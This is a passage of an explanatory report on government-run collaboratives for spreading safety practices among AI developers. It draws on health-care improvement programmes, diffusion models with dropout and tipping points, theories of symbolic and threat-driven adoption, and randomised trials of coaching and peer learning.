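# Government-run collaboratives for spreading safety practices among AI developers

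## What a government-run safety collaborative is

A government-run safety collaborative is a time-limited programme in which a public body, called the convenor, picks a few good practices and helps many organisations adopt them together. The convenor sets up, pays for and runs the programme. The participants measure themselves the same way and learn from one another. Government health services in the United States and Britain have run collaboratives since 1999. No government has yet run a full collaborative for AI developers, though US and British agencies have built some of the parts, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, factories and regulated industries.

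A collaborative is designed to end, and its convenor hopes that organisations will keep using the practices afterwards. Adoption here means that an organisation actually uses a practice, not just that it has promised to. Sustainment means that it keeps using the practice after the programme's support ends, and discontinuance means that it stops using a practice it had adopted.

### Known practices, uneven use

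In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They said in a joint statement that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practice. The statement gives no count of incidents, so the claim about prevention is expert judgement. Its clearest example is AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, where the contributors consider the science fairly mature and see the main problems as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove.

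*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

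Good practice is scattered among the companies. G42, an Emirati company, commits to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. OpenAI has a standing advisory group that reviews test results and recommends next steps to its leadership. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The frontier developers might therefore have something to learn from the others, although less advanced companies may also find it easier to write down promises that nobody presses them to keep.

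The gap is widest in risk governance (risk officers, board committees, audit), where the median is 20% and the best existing commitments add up to 75%. In risk analysis the figures are 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, since banks and airlines worked out these practices long ago, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, since there may be no mature method to copy yet. A collaborative spreads practices that already work somewhere, so it has little to offer in areas that lack them.

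These scores measure text, so a developer could raise its score by rewriting a document. A score of commitments cannot be used to distinguish real adoption from symbolic adoption, in which a developer announces or documents a practice without changing its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points to the same difficulty. It calls the industry's adoption of safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) inconsistent, and cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

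### The Breakthrough Series, step by step

Most collaboratives copy a model developed by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American organisation that had spent its first years teaching quality improvement to hospital staff and wanted faster results. Paul Batalden, one of its founders, sketched the design in late 1994. IHI's *The Breakthrough Series* (2003) describes the method after more than 50 collaboratives. *Scaling up Quality Improvement for Surgical Teams (QIST)* (Scrimshire, Booth and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same steps with the plan for a later English trial.

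**Choice of topic.** A topic qualifies if the knowledge is sound but not widely used, if someone has already used it to get better results in ordinary working conditions, and if current failures hurt many people somewhat or a few people badly. The English trial covered two practices for hip and knee replacement: treating anaemia before the operation, and clearing a common bacterium from patients who carry it. At one hospital group, infections with that bacterium had fallen from 0.75% to 0.25% of operations after staff began clearing it. The World Health Organization had recommended clearing it in 2016, but English hospitals still rarely did so.

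The convenor recruits a panel of 5 to 15 experts. Some know the research and others have achieved unusually good results in their own workplaces. One of them chairs, which takes a day or two a week for as long as the collaborative lasts.

The panel sets the aims and measures and writes a list of specific changes, called the "change package". IHI later began ranking the changes by how much they improved results, so that teams could start with the most effective ones.

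Organisations apply to join, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) traditionally took every applicant that accepted the terms. Each organisation names a team from several professions, and its senior leaders take responsibility for keeping the changes going after the collaborative ends. Before the first meeting, the team sets its aims and collects baseline data.

A collaborative usually holds three face-to-face learning sessions, and each team typically sends three people. Experts do most of the teaching at the first session, but at later sessions the teams increasingly teach each other by reporting what worked and what obstacles they faced.

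**Local trials.** Between sessions, the teams return to their own organizations and try the changes on a small scale. They plan a test, carry it out, study the data, and either make the change standard or adjust it and test it again. This is usually called a plan-do-study-act cycle.

Every team charts its measures over time and sends in a monthly report that the whole collaborative can see. IHI cut these reports from pages of description to a single page. IHI openly acknowledges that visible monthly targets also work through peer pressure.

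**Closing event.** Teams present their results at conferences and meetings, to an audience that includes organisations that did not take part.

A collaborative takes 6 to 15 months and involves 12 to 160 teams. The four recent programmes in *Evaluation of four learning collaboratives for improving diagnostic excellence in radiology* ran for 6 to 9 months, because preliminary work had shown that sites were unlikely to manage longer. Government versions can be much larger. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) launched one in 2000 that reached nearly 2,000 general practices. In the United States, the Bureau of Primary Health Care and the Veterans Health Administration also used the method.

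A government-run safety collaborative combines several elements. *Learning Collaboratives*, an overview for behavioural health, reports a systematic review that found 14 elements across 20 studies. In-person sessions, plan-do-study-act cycles and data collection each appeared in at least 15 of the studies, but research has not separated the effect of any one element from the rest. A convenor that copies the model for AI developers might therefore include elements that make no difference along with those that do.

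### How to recognise one

Four features mark out a collaborative:

1. Selected practices: the convenor has chosen a short list of things to do.
2. Help with adoption: participants get teaching, advice and contact with peers while they change their work.
3. Shared measurement: everyone tracks the same quantities in the same way.
4. An end date.

Health researchers define collaboratives a little differently. *The role of QI collaboratives in neonatology* lists five essential features: a target topic, experts, teams from several centres, a model for improvement and a series of structured activities. That list has no end date, but *Improving the Quality of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, a report on a pilot at 30 sites in Uganda, includes "time-limited" in its definition, and *Aiming for quality*, a review of national learning systems, describes collaboratives as temporary. The end date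 matters because it raises the question of what members do afterwards. That question does not arise for IMPACT, a network IHI founded in 2002, which used the same methods on many topics for an indefinite period and is not a collaborative by the four features.

A technical standard, such as the international standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), sets out how something should be done. It comes with no team of advisers and stays in force until someone revises it. A public pledge leaves even more to the organisation that makes it. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and each then wrote one with its own thresholds and wording.

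Industry associations come closer. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, lets its members share information about threats, and an association could in principle run every step of the Breakthrough Series. But the Forum has no end date, and its members decide what it works on.

A binding rule reaches organisations that would never volunteer. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. But rules can be narrow. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the incident-reporting duties in SB-53 and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a handful of developers and only the most serious events. A collaborative can complement standards and rules by teaching organisations to meet a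 standard or preparing them for a rule.

### Three measures of durability

Whether a change lasted can mean several things. *Measuring persistence of implementation* (Bowman, Sobo and colleagues, 2008) separates continued use of a practice's core elements from persistence of the better performance the practice produced. It also describes how performance may change once support stops. Performance may slip but settle above its starting level, or it may fall back to that level or below. With occasional booster sessions, it may repeatedly decline and recover. These patterns cover only the participants. A convenor also needs to know what happened to everyone else, and that takes three measures.

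- The share of the gain kept is the participants' remaining gain at follow-up divided by their gain at the programme's end.
- The remaining gap is adoption among participants minus adoption among non-participants at follow-up.
- New adoption after the end is the share of organisations that take up the practice only once the programme is over.

Here is an invented example. A convenor runs a one-year collaborative on a single practice and checks again two years after it closes.

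| Organisations using the practice (invented figures) | Before | At the end | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Outsiders | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Gap | 0 points | 40 points | 5 points |

Participants gained 60 points and still have 50 of them, or 83% of their gain. Yet their lead over outsiders has shrunk from 40 points to 5. A decline among participants accounts for only 10 of those 35 lost points, and the other 25 come from outsiders catching up. When the programme ended, 60 in every 100 outsiders were not using the practice, and at least 25 of those 60 had taken it up two years later.

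A convenor that reported only the 83% would claim a lasting success, while a critic who looked only at the 5 points would say that the spending achieved almost nothing. Both figures are correct, so judging between the two conclusions requires knowing why the outsiders changed.

One possibility is a background trend, meaning improvement that would have happened without the programme. In that case the collaborative mostly brought adoption forward by a few years, which may still matter a good deal for a safety practice. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* describes an extreme form, the "rising tide", in which an issue attracts so much attention that everyone starts working on it. A controlled evaluation then finds similar improvement in both groups. A programme can still add to the background improvement. In one evaluation of team training for operating theatres, deaths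 after surgery fell significantly even though annual mortality in the comparison group also dropped by 7%. The background trend can also be a decline, in which case a programme that holds adoption steady has succeeded.

The other possibility is spillover, meaning that outsiders adopted the practice because of the programme. They may have heard the results at the closing event or hired someone from a participating team. If so, the 5-point gap badly understates what the collaborative achieved, because some of the adoption it caused is counted in the comparison group. *Framework for identification and measurement of spillover effects in policy implementation*, a review of the health literature, found that researchers often cite spillover to explain surprising results but measure it only sporadically and unsystematically.

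Selection also complicates the comparison. Organisations that apply to a collaborative, with a chief executive's backing, are probably keener than those that stay away, and might have improved more anyway. Sometimes the convenor's partners choose the participants. In the Ugandan pilot, ten funded organisations each picked three of their own sites. Scrimshire and colleagues planned to address selection by enrolling 40 NHS trusts (the bodies that run English hospitals) and randomly allocating them to the anaemia practice or the infection practice, so that each group could serve as the other's comparison. Any background trend should then affect both groups equally. But the trusts would still be volunteers, so the results would be weak evidence of how a reluctant organisation would behave.

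The comparison between groups is hardest to preserve when evaluators want to know whether gains last. Scrimshire and colleagues limited spillover by holding the two groups' sessions on separate dates and promising each group training in the other practice after the evaluation. That promise gives hospitals a reason to wait, but it may leave no untrained group for a later follow-up. Bowman and colleagues lost their comparison without making any such promise. When they returned to a Veterans Affairs project on HIV care after its active year, some participating sites had stopped using the new methods and some comparison sites had started. They therefore compared sites with their own starting levels, and included only those that had improved significantly during the project. This can show whether successful sites kept their gains, but not how large a gap remained between participating and comparison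 sites.

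## Theory: why practices spread, and why they last or lapse

A follow-up can show that participants kept most of their gain without showing why. Several theories offer explanations, and they make different predictions about what happens when a programme closes. Some hold that practices spread between organisations by contagion. Others hold that organisations adopt practices to look respectable or to keep a regulator away.

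### What makes a practice easy to adopt

The best-known theory of adoption comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who published *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962. Rogers saw diffusion as a process of communication in which people hear about a new idea, over time, from others in their social system. He argued that five attributes of the idea largely determine how quickly people adopt it.

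Relative advantage is how much better the idea seems than what people do now. Compatibility is how well it fits their values, habits and equipment. Complexity is how hard the idea is to understand and use, and it slows adoption. Trialability is how easily someone can test the idea on a small scale before committing, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

The entries below are rough judgements about two safety practices for AI developers. One is a public address where outside researchers can report dangerous flaws in a model, with a promise not to sue them. The other is protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by the company's own staff.

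| Attribute | Public address for flaw reports | Protecting weights from insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Modest but quick: free reports of flaws | Possibly enormous, but only if someone would have stolen the weights |
| Compatibility | High: software companies already take security reports this way | Low: it gets in the way of researchers who want quick access |
| Complexity | A web page, a lawyer and someone to read the mail | New access rules, equipment and monitoring across the company |
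| Trialability | Easy to open for one model and close again | Hard to do by halves, since a thief needs only one gap |
| Observability | Anyone can look | Outsiders see almost nothing, and success looks the same as luck |

According to Rogers's theory, the public address should spread with little help. A convenor's money is better spent on protecting weights, because few companies would copy a practice they cannot see. Weight protection is also more likely to lapse than the public address, because outsiders would not notice if a company relaxed its access rules in a busy month.

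The Breakthrough Series (the IHI model that most collaboratives copy) addresses several of these attributes. Small local tests make a practice easier to try, and monthly reports that every team can read make it easier to observe. But the reports stop when the programme ends, so a practice that was hidden before may become hidden again.

The share of adopters usually follows an S-curve over time. It rises slowly at first, then steeply as people copy one another, and levels off as few non-adopters remain. Rogers divided the curve into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), an early and a late majority (34% each) and laggards (the last 16%). *Innovation Diffusion among Case-based Decision-makers* (2022) derives a similar ordering from a mathematical model in which people judge a product by their past experience with it. In the model, those with the highest aspirations,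 who are the least content with the old product, switch first.

Rogers also studied discontinuance. Some people drop an innovation for something better, and others because it disappoints them. In the case-based model, disappointment can send adopters back to the old product only if the new one serves some people worse, and a bigger shortfall makes a return more likely. Even people the new product serves well may go back, because bad experiences elsewhere lower everyone's opinion of it. A hospital might therefore abandon a practice that was working there after hearing that it had failed somewhere else.

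### A model with dropout

Rogers's account explains which practices spread faster but doesn't estimate how many organisations will still use a practice in ten years. For that, researchers often start from a model that Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published in 1969. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) explains that people in Bass's model adopt through an external channel, which carries information from the media and public bodies, and an internal channel, which carries word of mouth.

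In Bass's model, nobody stops using the product. That is reasonable for a television, but a safety practice that takes staff time every week is more like a subscription. In *The Diffusion of Services*, Libai, Muller and Peres (2009) add a dropout rate to the Bass model for services such as mobile phones and online banking. They compare a growing service to a "leaking bucket", with new customers pouring in while others drain away.

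Applied to a collaborative, the model looks like this:

dA/dt = (p + qA)(1 − A) − δA

A is the share of organisations using the practice, and dA/dt is its rate of change per year. The strength of the programme's push is p, and the strength of imitation is q. Imitation has more effect as A rises because there are more adopters to copy. Both act only on organisations that have not adopted, whose share is 1 − A. Each year a fraction δ of adopters drop the practice and rejoin the non-adopters. *Spatio-Temporal Patterns for a Generalized Innovation Diffusion Model* (2011) uses an equation of the same form and shows that everyone eventually adopts if δ is zero.

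When the programme ends, p falls to zero, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = A × [q(1 − A) − δ]

Adoption stops changing when either factor on the right is zero. One possibility is that A is zero, because with no adopters there is nobody to copy. The other is that q(1 − A) equals δ, which gives:

A = 1 − δ/q

This level is positive only if q exceeds δ. Adoption then moves towards it, whether it starts above or below. If q is δ or less, the bracket is negative at every positive level of adoption, so adoption falls towards zero.

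An adopter keeps the practice for an average of 1/δ years and, when almost no other organisation has it, persuades about q others a year to adopt it. It therefore recruits about q/δ organisations before dropping the practice. The practice survives without a programme if this number is greater than one.

In each of the following three invented cases, a programme with a push of 0.3 runs long enough for adoption to level off, then stops.

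| Rates per year (invented) | At the end | 5 years later | 10 years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4, δ = 0.1 | 87% | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| q = 0.1, δ = 0.15 | 71% | 42% | 28% | 0% |
| q = 0.4 until the end and 0.1 afterwards, δ = 0.1 | 87% | 60% | 46% | 0% |

With q = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, each adopter recruits up to four others, and most of the gain survives. With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.15, each adopter recruits an average of about two thirds of an organisation. The programme held adoption at 71% only by constantly replacing the organisations that gave up the practice, and an evaluator who saw only the 71% on the last day could not have known this.

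The last row is about visibility. If organisations copied one another mainly because they could read each other's monthly reports, ending the programme removes most of the imitation along with the programme's own push, and a practice that looked self-sustaining declines. The imitation can continue only if somebody keeps publishing the figures.

A push of 0.3 is also weak for a programme of ordinary length. With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.15, it would raise adoption from zero to only 25% after one year and 64% after five. A real collaborative would need a much stronger push to get near 71%.

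The resting level does not depend on the push. With q = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 again, if the programme stops when only 20% of organisations have adopted, adoption still climbs to 46% five years later and 66% after ten, on its way to the same 75%. A stronger programme would only have brought these gains sooner. Such spread after a programme stops is one way for outsiders to catch up with participants.

A convenor that cares about the long term should therefore spend on whatever will outlast it. With q = 0.1, halving the dropout rate from 15% to 7.5% a year raises eventual adoption from zero to 25%. Making a practice easier to run, or writing it into the job of someone who will still be there, may achieve more than recruiting another batch of teams.

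Libai and colleagues show that an analyst who fits the ordinary Bass curve to a market that loses customers overestimates p and underestimates q. In a collaborative, an analyst who ignored dropout would credit too much of the adoption to the convenor and too little to imitation.

### What the result depends on

These figures are illustrative, and none comes from data on safety practices. The basic condition, that imitation must exceed dropout, still holds under some changes to the model. Libai and colleagues let only the customers who stay spread good reports, which weakens imitation slightly and would lower the 75% to 72%. *Modeling diffusion of innovations with probabilistic cellular automata* uses discrete time steps and has individuals look at their neighbours. If everyone can see the whole population, average adoption again dies out unless imitation exceeds dropout.

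The result is much more sensitive to what happens to organisations that give up. The equation puts them back in the pool of possible adopters. Libai and colleagues point out that if organisations that give up never return, adoption eventually falls to zero whatever the other numbers are. They consider returns more realistic for most services and give the example of online banking, which some early customers left because it was clumsy and came back to once it had improved.

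Whether a safety practice is like online banking probably depends on why the organisation dropped it. A company that stopped testing because the tests were slow might resume when faster ones appear, but one that concluded the tests were useless would be harder to win back. Its staff may also tell others that the tests are useless.

### When one example is not enough

In the standard model, each adopter adds equally to the pressure on everyone else. Sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that this model describes the spread of information better than the spread of behaviour. People can learn news from one friend, but they usually want to see several others take up a costly or risky habit before they do so themselves. Companies have an extra reason to wait, because a developer that delays a product for safety testing loses ground to rivals that don't. The loss shrinks as more rivals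 delay too.

Replacing the imitation term qA(1 − A) with qA²(1 − A) is a simple way to include this. The square is there because the chance of meeting adopters on two separate occasions is A × A. After the programme ends:

dA/dt = A × [qA(1 − A) − δ]

Adoption can now stand still at three levels. Zero is one of them. The other two solve qA(1 − A) = δ, which gives:

A = ½ × [1 ± √(1 − 4δ/q)]

With q = 1 and δ = 0.16 (invented figures again), the square root is 0.6, and the two levels are 20% and 80%. The lower one is a tipping point. Below 20%, too few organisations see enough examples, and adoption falls towards zero. Between 20% and 80%, adoption grows by itself, and above 80% it falls back to 80%. A programme that stops at 15% therefore fails, but it would have succeeded if it had recruited ten more organisations in every hundred.

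Two years after the collaborative ends, an evaluator would have trouble telling the failing field from the successful one. Adoption stands at about 14% in the first and 27% in the second, so both would look roughly stable. After ten years, adoption is 9% in the failing field and 42% in the successful one. If practices have tipping points, a follow-up after a year or two may give very little indication of where adoption is heading.

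The threshold also affects whom to recruit. Scattered participants do as much good as clustered ones if there is no threshold, but if there is one, a convenor that can recruit only 15% of a whole field might do better to choose them all from one region or speciality where they make up half the organisations, provided those organisations mostly watch each other. If dropout is more than a quarter of q, the square root has no real value, so there is no tipping point and adoption decays from any level once the support stops.

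*Reinforcement-Driven Spread of Innovations and Fads* (2011) includes a model in which people adopt an innovation only after repeated exposure and later abandon it permanently. In that model, every innovation ends as a passing fad, and some people stay half-persuaded because the adopters who might have convinced them have already given it up. A collaborative could similarly leave some organisations half-persuaded if they attended a session and liked the idea but never met another user.

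### What changes with only a few firms

An equation for the share of a population that has adopted a practice works best when the population is large. *Agent-based and macroscopic modeling of the complex socio-economic systems* (2013) compares the Bass curve with a simulation of individual buyers and finds that the match improves as the number of buyers grows. Adoption may come close to a smooth curve across thousands of hospitals or factories, but it cannot do so across five frontier developers.

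If all five companies use a practice and each has an independent 10% chance of dropping it in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If just one does, adoption falls from 100% to 80%. In the threshold example, the difference between failure and success was smaller than one company.

More seriously, the equation assumes that organisations are interchangeable and that its rates are fixed. When an industry has only a few large competitors, each watches what particular rivals do. The others may follow within weeks if the market leader drops a practice, but may not care if the smallest company does. A new chief executive or an embarrassing accident can change q and δ for the whole industry. The model is still useful for thinking about what would keep a practice going in such an industry, but a forecast such as 75% has no real meaning for five companies.

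### Copying to look legitimate

Sociologists who study organisations have long doubted the assumption made so far, that an organisation either uses a practice or doesn't. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, even when the similarity doesn't make them more efficient. They proposed three pressures: governments and funders impose requirements, organisations that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful, and professionals carry the same training from one employer to the next.

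An organisation that adopts a practice under such pressure mainly needs others to see that it has done so. It can satisfy them with a policy document, a committee or a new job title, because outsiders can check for those. Changing the daily work takes more effort and does nothing more to satisfy people who never see it. This is the usual explanation of symbolic adoption. It doesn't require anyone to lie, since a hospital's managers may sincerely believe in a quality programme that its nurses have never heard of.

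The theory predicts that early and late adopters will behave differently. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, tested this on more than 2,700 American hospitals that could adopt total quality management, a method borrowed from manufacturing. Early adopters tailored it to their own needs and became more efficient, while later ones adopted the standard version and gained legitimacy. Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann (2021), in *The Sequence of Isomorphism*, found a similar pattern in surveys of quality management at universities and hospitals, where early adopters were more likely to want the tool for its practical effects. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found the same pattern among companies that join government programmes. Early joiners were more likely to cooperate substantively, while latecomers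 were more likely to cooperate only symbolically.

Another possible explanation is that latecomers do less with a practice because it helps them less, since the organisations with most to gain probably adopt it first. Staw and Epstein (2000) describe earlier research in which technical need predicted early adoption of an innovation but predicted later adoption less well. That fits both explanations equally well. The difference matters to a convenor because hands-on help could turn a hollow adoption into a real one, but cannot do much for an organisation that has little use for the practice.

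Departures from the standard version are not a reliable sign of symbolic adoption either. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) discuss how practices change as they spread, including to suit a particular organisation. In the hospital study, the hospitals that conformed to the standard programme had adopted it for show. A convenor that scores participants on how closely they follow the change package (its list of specific changes) could give the best marks to organisations that copied it without thinking.

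The legitimacy theory predicts that when a programme ends, developers will keep the visible parts of a practice longer than they keep doing the work behind them. Stopping the checks that a policy requires takes less effort than deleting the policy and is less likely to raise questions. Adoption measured from documents would then stay flat while actual use fell, mostly among developers that joined late. Developers may drop the documents too if the practice goes out of fashion or a newer one becomes the mark of a responsible organisation.

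This makes imitation in the Bass model look less reliable as a way to spread practices. If organisations copy what they see, and they see only announcements, then announcements will spread. A convenor that checks the actual work and publishes its findings makes it less attractive to copy the announcement alone, but that checking normally ends with the programme too.

### Joining to keep a law away

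Voluntary programmes cost companies money, and economists usually explain that companies join because the alternative might be worse. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a polluter and a regulator who know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. With a single company, some agreement always suits both sides. The company generally cuts pollution more when a law is more likely, and a high enough probability can lead to the best level for society, but doesn't always.

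*Participation in and Compliance with Public Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Xepapadeas and Passa, 2004) models a firm's choice of whether to join as a comparison of profits. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it does nothing and no law is passed, 95 if it joins, and 80 if a law forces it to act. If the probability of a law is r, a firm that stays out earns 80r + 100(1 − r), or 100 − 20r, on average. Joining is at least as profitable as staying out when r is 25% or more.

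When a programme ends, whether a firm keeps the practice should therefore depend on the chance of a law. If that chance is still 40%, the firm earns 95 by keeping the practice and an expected 92 by dropping it, so it carries on without a convenor. If the chance has fallen to 10%, dropping the practice earns an expected 98, so the firm drops it. The programme's closing matters only if firms read it as a sign of what the government will do next. Some might conclude that the government has lost interest, and others that it has given up on voluntary action and will now legislate.

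When several companies are involved, each would like the others to do the work. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Xepapadeas and Passa assume that the threat of a law falls as more firms join, so high participation weakens the reason to join. In the example, participation could settle where the chance of a law is exactly 25%, with some firms taking part and the rest relying on them. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, consider industries with only a few large firms and a rule that no agreement takes effect until a minimum number have signed. Under this rule, a firm has less reason to hold back if it knows the agreement will fail without it.

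A firm can also sign an agreement, ignore its terms and hope that no inspector comes. In Xepapadeas and Passa's model, the regulator therefore needs audits and fines as well as a credible threat. They cite a Canadian government report in which industries that relied on self-monitoring or voluntary compliance had a compliance rating of 60%, compared with 94% for those under federal rules with regular inspections. The industries may have differed in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole gap.

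In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) doubt that threats explain most government programmes. They cite a survey of 42 American voluntary environmental schemes, 31 of which were public programmes that companies could join. Many of the climate programmes began after President Clinton's proposed energy tax failed in 1993, when the government had little left to threaten companies with. None of the Environmental Protection Agency officials they interviewed thought threats had been important in creating the programmes. A case study of Johnson & Johnson found that the company joined several programmes mainly for benefits such as case studies, software, technical advice and meetings with other participants.

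Those benefits are close to what a collaborative provides. Lyon and Maxwell treat them as a small subsidy that a government offers when it cannot get a law passed. The two camps disagree about the EPA's 33/50 scheme for toxic chemicals. Xepapadeas and Passa count it as a success achieved under threat of legislation. Lyon and Maxwell say it grew out of requests from large polluters, who were already cutting emissions after bad publicity and wanted official credit for the cuts.

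If companies join because of the subsidy, what they do afterwards should depend on what it paid for. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms face only a fixed cost of adoption, such as the cost of replacing their lighting. Ending the programme gives them no reason to undo that change. But if a practice has running costs, a company that needed help to afford it will need help again next year. Most AI safety practices seem to require continuing staff time, because developers have to test each new model and keep monitoring access logs.

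Teaching has more lasting effects than cash, since companies rarely forget a method that saves them money. In *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (2007), Lyon and Maxwell argue that programmes can spread cost-effective techniques as long as the information is not competitively sensitive. Experiments on information sharing between rivals can test this condition. Lyon and Maxwell add that even a successful programme may show no detectable difference between participants and outsiders after its early phase, because the techniques spread to outsiders too.

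## Randomised trials: which parts of a collaborative work, and for how long

Random assignment deals with the problem that volunteers are keener than outsiders, but most published evidence for collaboratives lacks it. Scrimshire and colleagues cite a systematic review of 64 studies of health collaboratives, 83% of which reported a significant improvement in at least one measure. Only 10 of the 64 were randomised trials, and the reviewers thought studies of failed collaboratives were less likely to be published.

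Two large trials in health care tested collaboratives directly. Three trials in industry tested parts of a collaborative, such as peer meetings and expert advice. In two of the industry trials, researchers checked on the companies about a decade later.

### Coaching, calls and conferences

An American trial called NIATx 200 tested the main elements of a collaborative separately. The National Institute on Drug Abuse funded it in 2007 to find the "active ingredient" in an improvement method that more than 3,500 addiction-treatment organisations have used, according to *Systems consultation*, the protocol for a later project.

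Researchers randomly assigned 201 outpatient clinics in five states to four kinds of support, which lasted 18 months (Ford and Gilson, 2021, *Influence of participation in a quality improvement collaborative on staff perceptions*). Some clinics had monthly telephone conferences, in which staff from different clinics discussed their experiences with a coach. Some went to large face-to-face learning sessions, three in each state. Others had individual coaching, with a one-day visit followed by monthly one-hour calls (Ford, Robinson and Wise, 2016, *Adaptation of the Grasha Riechman Student Learning Style Survey*). The remaining clinics had all three.

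Every clinic aimed to shorten the wait between a patient's first contact and first treatment, keep more patients until their fourth session, and admit more patients.

| Support | Clinics | Fall in average wait | Rise in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conferences | 49 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Learning sessions | 54 | 3.5 days | No significant change |
| Coaching | 50 | 4.6 days | 19.5% |
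| All three | 48 | 4.7 days | 8.9% |

No form of support significantly improved the share of patients who stayed in treatment. Coaching cost an estimated $2,878 per clinic and the full package cost $7,930. The extra $5,052 paid for conferences and learning sessions, which shortened the wait by another tenth of a day.

The true difference in cost may be larger, because Quanbeck, Gustafson and colleagues (2011, *Disseminating quality improvement*) had no budget to measure what the clinics themselves spent. Sending a team to a conference probably takes more staff time than answering a monthly call. It is less clear why clinics with coaching alone gained more new patients than clinics with everything. The extra meetings may have distracted the clinics with everything, or the difference may be due to chance.

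The trial had no untreated clinics, only a minimal programme of telephone conferences for comparison, so a background trend could account for part of the 4.6 days. But the clinics that had only telephone conferences saw no significant fall, which makes a strong trend unlikely.

These results raise doubts about the Breakthrough Series' emphasis on learning sessions. Clinics may still benefit from their peers' experience, because a coach who advises several clinics can tell one what worked at another. The coach may do this better than a conference speaker because the coach knows what each clinic is struggling with. The trial suggests that a convenor with a limited budget should pay for coaches before conferences.

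### Adoption without better results

Scrimshire and colleagues published the results of their English surgical trial in 2022. They assigned 41 NHS trusts to the anaemia practice or to clearing the common bacterium, and none of the trusts had either practice in place beforehand. Fourteen trusts then dropped out because they did not confirm that they had the staff and resources to take part, which left 11 in the anaemia group and 16 in the infection group.

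Over a year of measurement, the trusts in the infection group followed the new procedure in 73.7% of operations, and those in the anaemia group screened patients in 61.1%. Anaemia screening varied widely between trusts, from 16.4% of patients at one to 98.1% at another.

These figures also leave out the trusts that quit. If those trusts were of average size and did nothing, the figures for all 41 trusts would be about 54% for the infection practice and 35% for anaemia screening. A convenor that counts everyone who signed up should expect results closer to these lower figures.

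Patients did no better. In the anaemia group, 2.9% of operations led to a blood transfusion, compared with 2.3% in the infection group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deep infections with the bacterium followed 0.13% of operations in the anaemia group and 0.14% in the infection group.

One reason is that few infections were left to prevent. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in infections from 0.75% to 0.25%, but the comparison group's rate was already far below the target. A background trend may already have brought infections down. Some trusts may also have missed cases, since four of the 27 reported no suspected infections.

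Another reason is that trusts often did the part of the practice that was easiest to count. Of the patients who were anaemic by the World Health Organization's definition, 48.7% received no treatment before their operation. The collaborative had let each trust choose its own threshold for anaemia, so some of these patients did not count as anaemic at their trust. Staff did change their work when they screened patients, so this isn't quite symbolic adoption, but screening without treatment costs money and cannot prevent a transfusion. A convenor that wants developers to test models for dangerous capabilities would have the same problem if it counted the tests and not what developers did about the results.

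Some trusts took up both practices during the trial, which also made the comparison between the groups less clear. When the researchers excluded these trusts as a check, recorded operations in the infection group fell from 12,930 to 8,607, so a third of that group's operations took place at trusts that had adopted anaemia care without the anaemia collaborative. Excluding them did not change the conclusions about patients, but their adoption of anaemia care shows that some of the adoption among the collaborative's participants might have happened anyway.

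Adoption was still rising several months into the year of measurement. Scrimshire and colleagues had allowed trusts six months to put a new practice in place, and concluded that they needed nine or ten. They also gave the trusts more help than planned, including a senior coach for each team and money for staff time. The programme paid for intravenous iron and antibacterial washes, on condition that trusts entered their data.

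Taking part cost an average of about £37,000 per trust. The researchers stopped measuring in November 2019, so the trial doesn't show whether trusts kept buying the washes with their own money. Lyon and Maxwell's account of voluntary programmes as subsidies gives some reason to doubt that they did, because the washes are a running cost.

### Learning from competitors

Unlike hospitals, private companies may have a lot to lose by teaching one another. *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* (Cai and Szeidl, 2018) reports a trial in Nanchang, a Chinese city of about 5 million people, that tested whether companies share what they know. A city government department invited every small company founded in the previous three years to join a business association, and about 5,400 were interested. The researchers chose 2,820 of them, randomly assigned 1,500 to groups of about ten, and told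 the other 1,320 that there was no room.

The managers in each group met once a month for a year. They usually toured one member's firm and then talked for several hours about subjects such as hiring, borrowing and suppliers. The meetings offered very little besides contact with peers. No expert taught the managers, and nobody gave them a list of practices to adopt.

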